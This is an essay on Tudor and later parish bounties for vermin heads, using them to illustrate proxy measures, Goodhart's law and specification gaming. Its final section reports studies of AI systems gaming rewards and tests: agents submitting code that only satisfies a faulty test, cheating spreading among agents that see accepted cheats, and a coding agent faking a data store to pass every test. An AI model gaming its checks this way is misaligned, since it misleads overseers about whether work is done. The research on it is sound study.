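Parliament used the heads of dead vermin as a proxy for protecting the harvest. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* explains that a proxy rarely matches the goal behind it because whoever sets it has limited time and money and can't include results that arrive later. A churchwarden had to pay when somebody brought in a dead rook in April, months before anyone could measure the harvest.

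*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) illustrates a perverse incentive with a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so starts giving marks for questions. The students then ask more questions, including some that get in the way of learning.

Goodhart's law comes from Charles Goodhart, an economist who observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control (*Embedded Agency*, 2019). Manheim quotes a later paraphrase, "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure." The law therefore describes a measure that was a reasonable guide to the goal before anyone rewarded it and became a worse one afterwards.

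Specification gaming, which AI researchers also call reward hacking, means satisfying an objective as written without achieving its purpose. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm learned to flip the block upside down instead.

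### The wrong animals

Parliament misdirected some of the killing when it wrote the list. The 1566 act put a bounty on kingfishers, which eat small fish and water insects, and on hedgehogs, which live mainly on beetles, worms and caterpillars. Killing them can have done very little to protect the corn. The kingfisher bounty makes slightly more sense if Parliament also wanted to protect fishponds, but kingfishers eat such small fish that they were never much of a threat to the food supply.

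The villagers who killed these animals weren't gaming the law. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, count an action as gaming only if it scores well and the people who set the task did not intend it. A hedgehog's head earned money, but Parliament wanted hedgehogs dead, so the mistake was in Parliament's aim rather than in how villagers responded to the bounty.

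Parliament's aims may also have conflicted. Manheim treats conflicting goals as a separate cause of failure, because there may be no single measure that serves all of them. Weasels, for example, ate the rats and mice on Parliament's list, so killing a weasel protected a farmer's hens but could have left the parish with more rats to pay for.

Stricter proof would not have solved either problem, and higher bounties would have made both worse. The only remedy was to change the list, as some parishes eventually did.

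### Heads instead of grain

Even for animals that did eat grain, the number of heads was only a rough measure of the crop damage prevented. Rooks are the strongest example in Parliament's favour, since they can damage crops heavily. But according to *Rook* (Toms 2013), the damage is usually local, and the birds lose interest in sown grain once it has sprouted. The churchwarden paid the same bounty whether a rook was killed over a newly sown field, where it might have done a lot of damage, or at its nest a month later, when it might have done almost none.

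Rooks also eat a lot of invertebrates. Toms lists earthworms and leatherjackets (crane-fly larvae) as the most common foods that parents bring to their chicks. Leatherjackets eat the roots of crops, so the benefit of killing a rook was smaller than the value of the grain it would have eaten.

The bounties for eggs and young birds were the least closely tied to the goal. *Rook*, a species page from the British Trust for Ornithology, gives a yearly survival rate of 79% for adult rooks but only 25% for birds in their first year. Many of the nestlings that villagers killed would therefore have died anyway, and Toms adds that shooting some of them leaves more food for the rest.

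Eggs were an even worse bargain. In *The Breeding Biology of the Rook Corvus frugilegus L. in Canterbury*, Coleman (1972) found that between 12.7% and 38% of eggs in several New Zealand rookeries produced a bird that left the nest in the 1967 season. Even at the highest rate, and if a quarter of young birds survived their first year, only about one egg in ten would have become a year-old rook. Taking eight eggs would then have reduced the next year's rooks by about as much as killing one adult, but the 1566 act paid the same for two eggs as for one adult.

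Rooks can also lay again after losing their eggs or newly hatched chicks. Pairs at Coleman's largest rookery laid 11 replacement clutches, so a boy who robbed nests early in the season could sometimes have gone back for more. Tudor rooks may have bred more successfully than New Zealand ones, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they would have to be very wrong to justify paying half the adult price for an egg.

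It is harder to say whether the bounties are an example of Goodhart's law. That would require evidence that the number of heads became a worse guide to grain saved once people paid for them, and nobody measured the connection before or after. This could plausibly have happened, because catchers had good reason to go where birds were easiest to catch instead of where they did the most harm. The 1566 act probably made this worse, because the reward no longer came from the farmer whose crops the bird might have been eating.

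*Embedded Agency* describes a more dangerous version, called extremal Goodhart, in which the link between a measure and its goal holds under ordinary conditions but fails when someone pushes the measure too far. Killing some sparrows might save grain, but killing nearly all of them might lose more grain to insects than it saved. Wisborough Green's *The Killing of Sparrows*, a history of the payments in one Sussex village, mentions China's campaign against sparrows in the 1950s. The harvest improved at first, but locusts then multiplied because there were no sparrows to eat them. The locusts worsened a famine that also had political causes and followed bad weather. Lovegrove thought sparrow numbers in England stayed largely stable, so English parishes probably never came close to this.

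### Keeping the quarry alive

In his review for Times Higher Education, Birkhead used a British government scheme to control grey squirrels as an example of hunters' interest in keeping their quarry alive. He wrote that it was discovered in 1958 that hunters were cutting off squirrels' tails to claim the reward, then releasing the animals so that they could breed.

Alfred Bossom, an MP, had predicted this five years earlier. In a written question, he said that people in Canada had been caught doing the same thing with other pests, and asked the government to require the whole carcass (Hansard, 1953, the official report of Parliament). The agriculture minister, Sir Thomas Dugdale, declined, saying that cutting the tail off a live squirrel was already a crime and that he didn't think the change was justified. Under the rules, people sent at least six tails at a time to a county pest officer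 and received a shilling for each (Hansard, 1953).

The government later doubled the reward to 2s. It paid for 145,000 tails in 1955 and 351,000 in 1957, but Hansard (1958) records that the squirrel population still grew considerably in 1957. Cutting off tails and releasing the squirrels could have contributed to both increases. But more squirrels and a higher reward would also have brought in more tails from honest trappers, so the totals don't show how common the trick was. According to Hansard (1958), the minister John Hare said the scheme was ending because it had failed to control the squirrels. He did not mention tails cut from live animals. By then the scheme had cost £81,000 over five financial years.

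If Birkhead's account is right, the tail-cutters gamed the specification by supplying the item the government had asked for while defeating the scheme's purpose. But this was a national scheme four centuries after the first Vermin Act, so it is no evidence of what people did in Tudor parishes. The trick would not have worked there either, because churchwardens generally paid for heads, which people could not take without killing the animal.

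Tudor catchers could still have protected their income by leaving some animals to breed. The 1566 prices for rooks seem to encourage this. Six eggs or three grown birds earned a penny, so four eggs, about one nestful, earned two-thirds of a penny, and four grown birds earned a penny and a third. Waiting for the eggs to become adults therefore paid double, as long as all four survived and the collector caught every one. This incentive is inferred from the price list, and there is no evidence that anyone acted on it.

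Leaving eggs to hatch and catching the adult birds would usually have been a bad plan. To earn as much as the eggs would have brought, a collector had to catch at least one adult for every two eggs left, and even in Coleman's most successful rookery only 38% of the eggs produced a fledgling. At that rate four eggs would have become about one and a half birds, worth a halfpenny, and the collector would still have had to catch them once they could fly.

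Someone with a rookery to himself could have made more money over several years by collecting eggs than by killing the adults, which would have gone on eating his neighbours' seed. Killing a pair of old rooks earned two-thirds of a penny once. Taking their four eggs earned the same, and the pair would probably lay again the next spring.

There is no evidence that anyone did this either, and it would have worked only if nobody else killed the parents. Few catchers could have counted on that, because the common law let people follow vermin onto private land. If one villager spared a rook, another could kill it and claim the third of a penny. Most of the Northamptonshire claimants brought in only a few animals a year, so they also had little bounty income to protect.

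Centuries later, two vestries still paid for old and young birds at the same two-to-one ratio. In 1826 Wisborough Green paid a halfpenny for an old sparrow and a farthing for a young one, and in 1830, according to Malpas Online, Malpas paid 6d a dozen for old rooks and 3d for young ones. If people had been exploiting the difference on any scale, the ratepayers either hadn't noticed or didn't mind.

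### False and careless claims

A false claim is different from specification gaming because the claimant hasn't met the rule's literal terms. For instance, someone who brought in a head from another parish had killed a real animal but was not entitled to the money.

Wisborough Green's last recorded payment looks suspicious at first because it seems to be almost three times what the parish owed. On 17 December 1851 the parish paid J. Rugman 7s 3d for ten dozen sparrows at a farthing each, which should have come to 2s 6d. Even at the higher rate for old sparrows, ten dozen would have cost only 5s. Three weeks earlier the parish had paid J. Mitchell the correct amount, 6d for two dozen.

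A clerical error is more likely than fraud. At a farthing each, 7s 3d is the price of exactly 29 dozen sparrows, so someone may have written or copied the number wrongly. Alternatively, the parish may have agreed a special rate without recording it. A cheat would more plausibly have exaggerated the number of sparrows than recorded a number too low for the payment.

This one entry is weak evidence of how honest claimants were in general. A successful fraud would look like any other payment in the accounts, so we can't conclude from the accounts that fraud was rare. Arithmetic mistakes are easier to find in them.

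### Comparison with AI training

People who train AI systems have a problem similar to Parliament's. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, but the score is a proxy for what the developers want. The comparison with the Vermin Acts is this report's own, not a finding of the AI studies.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which the reward and the goal diverged. The developers wanted a model that searched for information and answered questions correctly, but they also gave it points for searching, for citations that looked well grounded, and for following the right format. It could earn these points without getting the answer right. Reward and accuracy rose together early on, but later the reward stood at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers on test questions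 fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The parishes lack this kind of evidence for Goodhart's law because the churchwardens recorded only the payments, not whether the goal was being met.

Rewards can also encourage behaviour that breaks explicit rules, and other agents may copy it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one faulty test always rejected correct solutions. Their instructions prohibited code that merely produced the answer the test expected, and allowed them to stop and report the problem instead.

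Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of each other's work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw a rejected one still cheated. The models also differed, with Claude Opus 5.5 reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

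Vaid's experiments were limited to programming problems with one faulty test each, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. The models were not being trained during the experiments, so the results show how finished models behave when they can see what gets accepted. The closest parallel in a parish would be villagers bringing in heads from elsewhere after seeing a churchwarden pay a neighbour for such heads. This could have happened, but there is no evidence of it in the accounts.

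Bounties and AI training are most alike in what their rewards leave out. A churchwarden paid for a dead stoat and deducted nothing for the rats it would have eaten. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent whose task was to speed up a data store. Nobody had thought to specify that the store must keep the data it was given, and the agent made it six times faster and passed every test by regenerating the test's predictable values instead of storing them.

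Krentsel and colleagues distinguish gaps in the stated requirements from mistaken assumptions about the world. The Vermin Acts had both problems. Parliament set the bounty on stoats without accounting for their usefulness, and it was wrong about how hedgehogs affected food.

The likeness is weaker in how hard anyone searched for loopholes. Coding agents can produce and test solutions orders of magnitude faster than people. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good learning algorithm may find a loophole that a poorer one would miss, so the same flaw in a reward matters more as algorithms improve. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a related effect when they compared models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In all four pairs, the trained model gamed its tasks more often, by 32% to 170%.

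Villagers were much less thorough than a learning system would be in looking for ways to exploit the bounties. They had other work to do, some hunted partly for fun, and they could try out a scheme for farming rooks in only one breeding season a year. As far as anyone knows, no villager found the flaw in the egg prices, though a learning system that could run through thousands of simulated seasons might well have found it.

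Parishes could also change the reward. Krentsel and colleagues recommend that people revise an AI system's requirements and tests based on evidence from real use, because an agent working to a fixed test can't discover that the test is wrong. A vestry did something like this whenever it lowered a bounty or dropped an animal from the list.

But the vestry's evidence was mostly about what the bounties cost. Ratepayers could easily see that they were spending too much on sparrows, but they had no comparable way to discover that they were wrong to treat hedgehogs as vermin. Cosgrove was still paying 4d for each hedgehog in 1802, more than two centuries after Parliament listed them.
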